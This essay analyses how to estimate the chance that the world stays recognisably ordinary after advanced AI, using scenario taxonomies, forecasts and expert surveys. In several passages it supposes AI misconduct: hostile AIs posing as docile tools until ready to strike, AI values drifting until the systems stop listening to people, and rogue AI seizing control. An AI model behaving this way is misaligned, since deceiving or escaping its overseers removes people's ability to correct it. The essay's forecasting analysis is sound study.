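# The probability that the world stays ordinary after advanced AI

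## What the question is and why risk estimates depend on it

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sum up their view in one number, informally called p(doom), which is the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or do equally permanent damage. Such estimates are older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that people who had examined the matter typically put the total risk of such a disaster this century, from all causes, at 10–20%. He warned that these figures relied heavily on subjective judgement.

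If somebody puts the probability of doom from AI at 10%, what do they expect in the other 90%? Lovre's *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* summarises the common answer on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. Either humanity fails to make a very powerful AI do what people want and everyone dies, or it succeeds and something near utopia follows. Lovre admits that this summary is simplified.

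A third possibility is that very capable AI arrives and the world goes on looking much as it does now, with jobs, elections and hospital waiting lists. An outcome is ordinary if the world still resembles today's at a stated date after the AI breakthrough, and transformed if it no longer does, for better or worse. The ordinary share is the probability of an ordinary outcome, given that the breakthrough happens.

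The meaning of the 10% depends on how the risk is defined. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, a 2023 forum thread about what people with low estimates expect instead of doom, Matthew Barnett replied that his own figure depended on the definition. His estimate was low for AI systems suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone, but higher for humans going extinct or losing power from any cause, especially over very long periods.

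### The basic terms

The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside Bostrom's. In practice, this means extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Bostrom lists three kinds besides extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets near the most that technology could give it. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches that level, but in a dismal way that nobody can repair. In subsequent ruination, humanity has good prospects, but later events permanently destroy them.

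Stagnation doesn't fit a simple division of outcomes into doom and everything else. One form of it is what Bostrom calls plateauing, where progress flattens out somewhat above the present level and stays there. A world that stayed ordinary forever would therefore be an existential catastrophe in his sense, even if everyone in it lived comfortably. He thought the pace of modern change made this threat look less imminent, and his example of a cause was a stable global regime that blocks new technology. But a world that looks ordinary on a given date can also be a catastrophe, depending on what can still happen afterwards.

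Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The research group AI Impacts defines it in its surveys as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older definition of HLMI, which Sarma and colleagues also give, requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The older definition is much easier to meet, so a forecast under one definition cannot be used as a forecast under the other.

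Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered another term, "transformative AI", for use in deciding where to give grants. It means AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Transformative AI*, plex, Yaakov T and Worley point out that the term describes the effects of AI systems on the world, unlike AGI and HLMI, which describe what the systems can do.

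If advanced AI is defined as AI that has remade the world, the probability that the world stays ordinary after it is zero by definition. The question therefore has to define advanced AI by its capability and leave its effects open. One clause of Karnofsky's more detailed definition does this. It covers AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. He thought such AI would quite likely bring on a transition of the size he had in mind, but he noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. An ordinary outcome is one in which the capability arrives but the transition does not, or does not by the date in question.

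Others use "transformative AI" more loosely than Karnofsky does. *Defining and unpacking transformative AI* notes that some people call AI transformative if its effects match those of electricity or the internal combustion engine. A change of that size might leave a world that most people would call ordinary.

### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI*, published in 2023 by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, lists possible futures and includes the ordinary outcome as a separate category. They took the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds, each corresponding to a possible answer to open problems in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute.

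In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls fairly soon. Making AI reliable may cost so much that people remain better value for most jobs, and its history comes to resemble that of nuclear power. In Futurama, AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but people still use it as a tool and get used to it, as they did to computers that beat them at chess. The technology is similar in AI-Dystopia, but governments and companies watch everyone, a tiny elite takes the gains, and rulers no longer depend on subordinates who might refuse an order. In Singularia, AI improves itself without human help until it resembles an alien civilisation, and it treats humanity kindly. In Paperclipalypse, the same kind of AI is hostile or indifferent to humanity, which dies out. The name comes from the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

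Aaronson and Barak's flowchart first separates AI-Fizzle from the other four worlds, then divides those four by whether civilisation recognisably continues. It does in Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but not in Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Bettors have since put prices on the five worlds in *Which AI future will we get?*, an online prediction market that makes the same distinction.

Civilisation also continues in AI-Fizzle, but mostly because the breakthrough never comes, so that scenario is little help in judging what would follow a breakthrough. Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI could instead fizzle by political fiat, as many people think nuclear power did. Capable systems might then exist while governments kept them out of use, and the world would stay ordinary even with advanced AI.

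Unlike a single probability of doom, the scheme shows that a recognisable world can be a miserable one. Aaronson and Barak add that the same future might be Futurama to some of its inhabitants and AI-Dystopia to others. A recognisable world can also be very different from today's. They describe Futurama as a revolution on the scale of the scientific, industrial or information revolutions, so its AI could count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition. Two people who agree about everything that will happen in the next fifty years could therefore still disagree about whether the world will have stayed ordinary.

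Soon after the essay appeared, one reader objected that Aaronson and Barak group worlds by outcome and name each group after its most typical member. The groups look distinct because the typical members they chose differ greatly. But two worlds that differ in a single decision by one person might fall into different groups, and a list of outcomes gives little guidance to anyone who has to act before the outcome is known.

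In the comments under the essay, the physicist John Preskill asked where to put a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson answered that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks of such a life as heaven, hell or neither. Those three worlds fall on both sides of the line between recognisable and unrecognisable. The essay partly addresses this problem, since Aaronson and Barak said that they were describing extreme cases, that mixtures were possible and that humanity could shift from one world to another. But anyone who assigns probabilities to the five worlds has to draw the boundaries that the essay left vague, and the probability of an ordinary world can change a good deal depending on where they are drawn.

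Other classifications have no separate category for the ordinary outcome. The blogger Zvi's *Stages of Survival* also lists five outcomes, distinguished by whether AGI exists, who controls it and whether catastrophe follows. One of them, permanent human control without catastrophe, could describe a world much like ours or one that nobody alive today would recognise.

### Three positions

The first position is that ordinary outcomes are likely. Its best-known holders are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who regard AI as a normal technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". The writer Freddie deBoer, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World*, complains that public debate offers utopia or apocalypse and leaves out a world that mostly carries on. Lovre offers weaker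 support for this position, expecting a future more like the present, a compromise among many parties. Lovre's reasons include a slow approach to any AI that could overpower humanity and abilities so uneven that a superhuman mathematician may be unexceptional at other tasks. But the same list has weaker AIs fundamentally changing the world before superintelligence arrives, so a future of middling value need not look like today.

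Others think transformation is the most likely outcome. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal-welfare campaigners, puts this most bluntly. It argues that only two futures are plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. Some campaigners expect AGI to solve the technical problem of growing meat without animals while the legal obstacles remain. The essay replies that AGI replaces judgement as well as labour, in politics as much as in the laboratory, so nobody should expect today's politics to survive it. This argument infers what will happen from what AI can do, and much of the dispute is about the steps between the two. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three successive stages: a capability exists, people put it to work, and society measurably changes. The gaps between these stages have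 been long for some past technologies, though they add that sufficiently capable AI might shorten them by helping with its own deployment. CFG, the think tank behind *The future of AI*, also rules out business as usual, but on the basis of a weaker claim, that even today's AI, widely adopted, would change work and culture. In one of CFG's own scenarios, AI stalls and people come to see it as just another tool, which is a fair description of an ordinary world.

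On the third view, an ordinary world is possible but brief. The closest statement of this view is in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and their main opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers on the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's side accepts that AI will behave like a normal technology for a while. When it takes over one task, workers move to another, and when it speeds up one part of research, another part holds back the rest. This lasts until something close to "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, only faster and cheaper. Such systems would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks, so the adjustment would stop working. Aaronson and Barak describe a darker way for the ordinary period to end, in which people believe until the last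 day that they are living in Futurama, because hostile AIs pose as its docile tools until they are ready to strike.

The joint essay also shows how much the forecast depends on which breakthrough is meant. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were built and deployed within a decade, but they doubt this can happen so quickly. In their view, general intelligence depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, so building it would take long practice in the real world, which would limit the pace. Both camps therefore expect the world to stay ordinary for some time after a lesser breakthrough, but not after such rapid deployment of strong AGI.

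### Why an assessor needs the number

The meaning of a risk estimate depends partly on how likely the world is to stay ordinary, which affects several things, including when the danger comes. If transformation follows the breakthrough within a year or two, most of the risk falls in that short span, and so does most of the chance to reduce it. If the world stays ordinary for decades, the risk can spread over all of them, and people have more time to learn from accidents. In the Futurama scenario, AI systems sometimes cause harm, mostly through human negligence or malice, and people can respond. Aaronson and Barak point out that in Paperclipalypse there need be no stage at which AI kills a few thousand people and raises the alarm. Two people who both estimate the risk at 10% may therefore disagree completely about whether humanity will get a warning.

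The value of preparation also depends on which future is likely. Aaronson and Barak think regulation matters little if AI fizzles. In Futurama, they would want it to keep power from concentrating in a few companies or governments, and to treat AI somewhat like medicines, with trials before mass release. They think rules would be unnecessary in Singularia, and that all but the most draconian might be futile in Paperclipalypse. *The future will be weirder than that* applies the same reasoning to charities: courses that teach their staff to use AI have "an expiration date", because they stop being useful once AI outperforms the staff. A programme that needs ten years to produce results is worth its cost only if the world it was designed for will probably still exist by then.

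Aaronson and Barak suggest a way to avoid this problem. They say that ordinary rules could at best delay Paperclipalypse, so one might concentrate on the other scenarios however likely one thinks Paperclipalypse is. But this applies only to ordinary measures. A government choosing between medicine-style trials and an enforced worldwide halt still has to judge which scenario it faces, and so does a funder with one budget for both kinds of work.

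Suppose the earlier 10% estimate covers the years up to some date. If the other 90% consists of worlds that AI has already changed for the better, people who reach that date are past most of the danger, apart from what Bostrom calls subsequent ruination. If it consists of ordinary worlds, people still live with the technology that worried the person who made the estimate, and the 10% covers only the first part of the risk. However, a world may still look ordinary after its outcome has been settled. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy remarks that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen.

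## Stating the question so that it has an answer

To estimate the probability that the world stays ordinary after advanced AI, a forecaster must first choose three things: the AI breakthrough that the estimate assumes (the trigger), the test for whether the world still resembles today's, and the time at which the test applies (the horizon). Forecasters often leave one of these open and then argue about the number. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists this as a common mistake: people use the same words to forecast very different things.

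### The trigger

If the trigger is transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, the probability that the world stays ordinary is close to zero by definition. This is easy to miss when an argument uses the term without defining it. *The future will be weirder than that* claims that there is no plausible middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. If "transformative" describes effects, the claim is partly true by definition, because some huge change has to follow. But the essay is about superintelligent AI, which is defined by capability, and evidence can count for or against that version of the claim.

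Karnofsky's more detailed definition has the same problem, except in its clause about most of the world's jobs. AI that can replace human scientists qualifies if the technology it develops drives a transition of the required size. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons qualify if they drive such a transition themselves.

Definitions by effect are also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the question of what would count as a radical change to society, welfare, wealth or power, and finds it far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Open Philanthropy reports that most people who come across its definition misunderstand it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Its charts of human well-being and empowerment show a larger change after the industrial revolution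 than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

So the trigger has to be something AI systems can do. AGI is hard to use as the trigger because people disagree about whether it already exists. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99.9% with extra software that preserved its reasoning between steps, but the benchmark's organisers cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

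Others set a higher standard for AGI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks developers must first solve problems with continuous learning, memory and reasoning. He expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

If Brockman is right, the trigger has already happened, and the ordinary share a few weeks later was about 100%, since people still went to work and governments still governed. That is almost no evidence of what would follow a system that could do every job. Over a long horizon, an estimate based on such a weak trigger becomes a general forecast of the future, because a condition no longer rules anything out once it has come true.

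HLMI is a far more demanding trigger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked many of them when HLMI would be feasible. They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The definition therefore excludes HLMI's effects, and HLMI could exist while hardly any company used it.

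Even with a careful definition, small changes in wording can change forecasts a great deal. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. Some respondents may have thought the second question required companies to adopt the machines, despite instructions to the contrary, or their answers may have shifted because they first had to think about particular occupations. Whatever the cause, the probability of the trigger and the ordinary share should be based on the same wording.

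Some triggers fall between these two. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He separately estimates the "diffusion gap", the time until AI actually does half of those jobs. He thinks there is a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. An estimate of the ordinary share also needs to separate what AI could do from what it has done.

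In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a narrower trigger, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 they all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response published the same month, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. A system that met this definition might still be unable to nurse a patient or repair a roof, so the world could remain ordinary after it arrived for reasons that would not apply after HLMI.

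However, if the trigger is a weaker form of AI, stronger AI may soon follow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, since several separate obstacles would all have to be insurmountable. With low confidence, it rates two other outcomes as more likely: progress stops before AGI, or it continues fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. Alexander's median estimate is four years between AGI, as he defines it, and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. This is shorter than his median diffusion gap, so the stronger systems would probably arrive while companies were still adopting the weaker ones. An estimate "given AGI" therefore has to account for whatever stronger AI comes afterwards. Assuming that AI stays at the level of a competent office worker for thirty years would mean estimating a different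 and probably less likely scenario.

### The test of resemblance

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) observes that AI will be transformative in many ways. The world could therefore change beyond recognition in one respect and hardly at all in another. Four tests of whether the world has stayed ordinary seem reasonable, and each covers something the others don't.

Economic growth is the easiest criterion to measure. By this criterion, a world counts as ordinary if its output never grows by more than 30% in a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. This is lenient. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy would be about a third larger after ten years. At 29% a year, it would be nearly thirteen times its current size, and the world would still count as ordinary. A limit on total growth over the whole period would exclude this case.

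Another test is whether humans still control the main institutions, such as governments, courts, armies and large companies. A commenter in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* suggested asking whether some group of humans could still change the direction of civilisation if they wanted to, which is a better question than who holds office.

One could also ask whether most adults still work. The answer depends on what counts as work, and a small drop in employment could change it, since many adults already have no job. Finally, one could ask whether the population has collapsed. This test needs a numerical threshold, because low birth rates could shrink the population over a century even without AI.

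The table applies the four tests to one published scenario, described below, and to four invented worlds.

| World | Growth below 30% | Humans in control | Most adults work | No population collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's retirement scenario | Not stated | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Elected governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income; output grows 5% a year | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
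| Robot factories double world output every two years; the law reserves jobs and public offices for people | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An engineered disease kills half of humanity; the survivors rebuild the old institutions | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| One dictator rules the world with AI police; people keep their jobs and output grows 3% a year | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

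The dictatorship passes every test, although few people would say it resembles today's world, where dictators govern many countries but none governs all of them. Excluding the dictatorship would require adding a test for how widely humans share power.

Matthew Barnett's scenario, posted in the same thread in June 2023, is the hardest to classify. He thought it was the most likely future. In it, AI improves steadily, so researchers roughly know what is coming. Governments pass wide-ranging laws before AI becomes dangerous, and companies spend billions of dollars on safety to pass audits. The AI systems turn out mostly friendly, with slight flaws in their values. Competition then pushes people to automate almost every job, including management, which gives AIs effective control of the world. Wages fall to nearly zero and humans retire. A large welfare state pays those who owned no capital.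 Inequality is very high, but the vast majority are materially better off than people normally were in 2023.

Is a world ordinary if there has been no disaster and a retired person might live much like a comfortable pensioner today, but hardly anyone works and AIs run everything?

The scenario could also end badly. Greg Colbourn, who started the thread, replied that even subtle flaws in the AIs' values could destroy nearly everything worthwhile about the future, which would be an existential catastrophe without sudden extinction. A month earlier, Barnett had described a similar path with a worse ending. Growth speeds up at least tenfold, to about 30% a year, and humans retire and keep their official titles while AIs hold the real power. The AIs' values then drift until the AIs stop listening to people, and humanity loses all influence or dies out, possibly within decades. Barnett gave this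 version less than even odds, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the danger and ask it how to prevent it.

Humans retire in both versions, so measuring population or living standards at that stage could not show which one had happened. For a risk estimate, it is safer to count Barnett's world as transformed, because people there may already have lost the power to correct a mistake. Someone asking whether pensions will still be paid might reasonably classify it differently.

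Familiar labels don't settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Its main criterion is that AI remains a tool under human control, which is closest to the second test. A world could pass that test and still become unrecognisable in other ways, as much of the world did after electricity.

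Somebody also has to judge the result. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts who answer repeated surveys about AI. One question asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this figure as a plain probability and later corrected the wording. An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, even though they would all be certain that most of the panel would choose a different one.

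### The horizon

A horizon can be a calendar date or a number of years after the trigger. Calendar dates are simpler, but they mix different cases. If the date is 2100, a trigger in 2030 gives AI seventy years to change the world, while a trigger in 2095 gives it five. If two forecasters agreed about how fast AI changes the world after the trigger, the one who expects the trigger later would still report a higher ordinary share.

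Counting from the trigger removes this problem if people can agree on when the trigger happened. They cannot agree on this for AGI, as Brockman and Hassabis show. A capability with a published test is much easier to date.

The answer also depends on how many years after the trigger the question covers. Alexander notes that the personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He thinks AI could spread faster, partly because it can help companies install it, but that regulation could hold it back. On his figures, there is an even chance that AI still does less than half of knowledge work ten years after AGI. The probability that the world is still ordinary two years after the trigger therefore mostly reflects how quickly companies buy software and regulators approve it. Since this probability falls as the horizon lengthens, it is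 better to give separate figures for, say, five, twenty and fifty years.

Anyone giving an estimate should also say whether the world has to pass the test only on the final day or throughout the period. A world that recovered after ten years under a global dictator might pass on the final day. "Still ordinary" is more useful if it means the world passed the test throughout.

### Peter Wildeford's forecast for 2100

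One published forecast is detailed enough to show how these choices affect the probability. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who was then joint head of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made it in *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session. He gave these probabilities for the state of the world at the end of 2100.

| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
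|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, in the sense that 2023 was broadly like 1946 | 73% |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with another moral disaster, such as mass abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| AI does what people want, and the future is really great | 5% |
| A dictatorship controls the world after someone deliberately misused AI | 4% |
| Humans are extinct from some other cause, such as nuclear war or a pandemic | 2% |
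| A rogue AI has made humans extinct | 1% |

Wildeford's test is generous because it allows as much change over the next 77 years as there was from 1946 to 2023, a period that brought computers, the internet and the end of most colonial empires. It rules out growth above about 30% a year and existential disaster, though he ends the list with "etc".

The forecast isn't conditional on very capable AI arriving, so the 73% includes both worlds where it arrives and changes little and worlds where it never arrives. To estimate the probability that the world stays ordinary after advanced AI, we have to exclude the worlds where it never arrives.

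Let b be the probability that the trigger happens by 2100. The probability that it does not happen is 1 − b. Suppose that every world without the trigger is ordinary. Those worlds then account for 1 − b of the 73%, and the rest of the 73% must come from worlds with the trigger. Dividing that remainder by b gives the share of trigger worlds that are ordinary:

ordinary share = (0.73 − (1 − b)) / b

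If b is 0.8, the ordinary share is about 66%. It is 46% if b is 0.5, and only 10% if b is 0.3. The share falls as b falls because the other six outcomes add up to 27%, and the assumption places all of them in worlds with the trigger. The less likely the trigger is, the larger the fraction of those worlds they take up. If b were below 0.27, the six outcomes together would be more likely than the trigger, and the assumption would have to be wrong.

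The assumption is too strong, because a nuclear war or a pandemic could end the ordinary world without advanced AI. If some worlds without the trigger are not ordinary, more of the 73% has to come from worlds with it, so the formula gives a minimum for the ordinary share of those worlds. The maximum is 73%, as long as the trigger does not make an ordinary world more likely.

The value of b has to come from the same forecaster. Wildeford found AGI too poorly defined to forecast, so he forecast the arrival of what the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire calls "minimal menace" AI, which he described as AI capable of causing existential risk autonomously. He gave it a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. For this trigger, b in 2100 is between 0.5 and 0.8, so the ordinary share is at least 46%. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2054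 and 2400, b is about 0.54 and the minimum is about 50%. A reader who saw only the 73% might have thought Wildeford was much more confident than this that the world would stay ordinary after dangerous AI arrived.

He also estimated a 28% chance that, if minimal menace AI exists by the end of 2070, it will cause an existential disaster within the following hundred years. The remaining 72% is not comparable to the 73% in the table. It is conditional on minimal menace AI existing by the end of 2070, covers a period that could run to 2170, and includes every future without such a disaster, however strange. The table's figure does not have that condition, and it covers only worlds like ours up to 2100.

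Wildeford warned that forecasts more than 75 years ahead are very hard to make and that his views were in flux. In a later podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, he argues that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. His 2023 numbers are useful here as a worked example, but they may well no longer reflect his view.

### A sentence to fill in

A well-posed estimate fits into one sentence:

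> If AI can do [a capability, with a way to check it] by [date], there is an X% chance that the world passes [tests, with thresholds] throughout the next [number] years, as judged by [a person or panel]. This estimate includes the effects of any stronger AI that follows.

For example, the capability might be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060, and the period might be twenty years. The tests might be that world output never grows by 30% in a year, humans can still change the direction of their governments, at least four in ten adults work, and the population never falls by a quarter. Other people may prefer different thresholds, but stating these makes it clear where they disagree.

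Filling in the first blank with a capability avoids the definitional trap. The word "if" makes the question conditional on advanced AI, which rules out using Wildeford's 73% as an answer, because that figure is not conditional on it. The answer also depends on which assumptions still apply after the trigger. Lifland and colleagues assume no major deliberate slowdown when they forecast the arrival of their AI researcher, which is reasonable for a forecast of what developers could build. But if an estimator keeps that assumption for later years, the ordinary share leaves out every world that stays ordinary because governments restrict the technology.

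The named tests prevent the most common mistake, treating "no catastrophe" as "ordinary". In Wildeford's forecast, rogue AI, dictatorship and extinction add up to 16% of all futures, which is 32% of the futures with the trigger if b is 0.5. Subtracting that 32% from 100% would put the ordinary share at 68%, but the formula gives 46%, again assuming that every world without the trigger is ordinary. The 22-point difference is made up of worlds where people are doing well, or even wonderfully, but little of today's world is left.

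## What surveys and forecasting platforms already say

Large groups of AI researchers and forecasters have answered questions close to the one just set out, but none of the questions below matches it completely. Some assume that advanced AI arrives but ask whether its effects will be good or bad, not whether the world will still resemble today's. Others ask how much the world will change but don't assume that advanced AI arrives. Each result therefore needs converting into an estimate of the ordinary share, and in one case no conversion works.

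### Good, bad or neutral

In the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,704 researchers divided 100% among five kinds of effect that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might have on humanity "in the long run". They had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives their answers. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey in the series.

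| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The 2023 medians add up to 75% because the middle answer in each row can come from a different person. The means add up to 100%, so the mean of 21% better summarizes the probability the group as a whole gave to a neutral effect.

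This 21% is not the ordinary share, even though the question has the right condition and a demanding trigger, because "neutral" measures value and an ordinary world can be better or worse than today's. If HLMI led to cures for several cancers and a shorter working week, while people still had jobs, mortgages and elections, most respondents would probably call that good on balance. The worldwide dictatorship in the previous section passed all four tests of resemblance, but most would call it bad. Someone who thinks the gain in wealth and the loss of control in Barnett's retirement scenario cancel out would call it neutral, although it fails two of the tests.

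Adding rows together doesn't produce a reliable upper limit on the ordinary share either, because the question has no date. An ordinary world would hardly count as extremely good (the survey's example is rapid growth in human flourishing) or extremely bad (human extinction), which leaves the three middle rows, whose means sum to 68%. But someone who expects forty ordinary years followed by utopia should put that future in the top row. The ordinary share twenty years after HLMI could therefore be above 68%, even 90%, without contradicting anybody's answer.

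The number of options on the form may also explain part of the result. The median for a neutral effect was 20% in both 2016 and 2023, which is what an even split among the five options would give. People who have little idea how to divide a probability often drift towards dividing it evenly. The researchers did not simply do this, since they gave extremely bad effects only 9% on average.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2047 to 2042. On a separate question, about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio gives no figure for a neutral effect, and one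 can't be inferred from the extinction results, because the two-point rise in the mean could have come from any of the other outcomes.

Two other polls have a similar-looking middle group. Tech Brew (2025) reports that University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, 33% of whom said AI's benefits and risks were roughly equal. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of them expected a good long-run effect and 29.1% a bad one, which leaves about 22%. Both middle figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and a person who thinks the benefits and risks are equal may think both are enormous.

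### Does a neutral outcome make sense?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, doubts that the world would stay normal after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and he calls the survey "full of contradictions". Almost everything that depends on human work could change, so it is hard to see why respondents would give a fifth of the probability to an outcome that is neither good nor bad.

Large effects can cancel out, though rarely exactly, which partly answers the objection. Suppose the net value of HLMI follows a bell curve centred on zero, and we call the effect neutral if it lies within one unit of zero. If the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the effect, is one unit, the probability of a neutral effect is 68%. If it is ten units, the probability is 8%. An answer of 21% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.8 units, so a researcher who gives it may still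 expect effects well outside the neutral range. The objection is strongest when a researcher expects far larger effects than that, because they should then give a much lower figure.

The survey also asked 298 respondents how likely HLMI was to dramatically increase the pace of technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten". The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, which leaves 20% for no such increase within thirty years. Yet the three moderate effects in the value question received 68% on average. Even if that entire 20% went to moderate effects, about 48 points would still have to come from worlds where technology improves roughly ten times faster.

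The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because it matches a median with a mean and only some respondents answered both questions. Many researchers may believe that technology could advance rapidly while people end up only somewhat better or worse off. Others may never have compared their two answers. In either case, a moderate score for value does not mean that the respondent imagined a world like today's.

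Zvi's objection is a good reason not to expect a neutral outcome in the long run, but a much weaker one for the first few years, because companies and governments would need time to adopt HLMI. The median respondent thought there was a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI.

These answers about the pace of technology are also more useful than the question about value for estimating the ordinary share, because they are conditional on HLMI and have definite horizons. If a tenfold increase in the pace of technology would make the world unrecognisable, the ordinary share is at most about 80% after two years and 20% after thirty. It could be lower, since a war or a coup could end ordinary life without any increase in pace. It could be higher if people can absorb much faster technical change and still live much as they do now. Economic models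 are needed to estimate whether total output would speed up as well.

Grace and colleagues report that the medians on these two questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have a settled view of what would follow HLMI, even though they now expect it sooner. Or they may be using 20% and 80% as convenient round numbers for "unlikely" and "likely".

In a related question, respondents judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Someone can accept that such an increase could happen and still think it probably won't, so this is not quite a 50% forecast of one.

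### How big an effect by 2040?

The LEAP panel's question is closer to a test of resemblance because it is about the size of AI's impact. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, and the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists gave probabilities for the level that AI would reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. The level names suggest that a level 7 technology comes along about once a decade, a level 8 once a century and a level 9 once a millennium. The table shows the average probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The first row is 100% minus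 the other three.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

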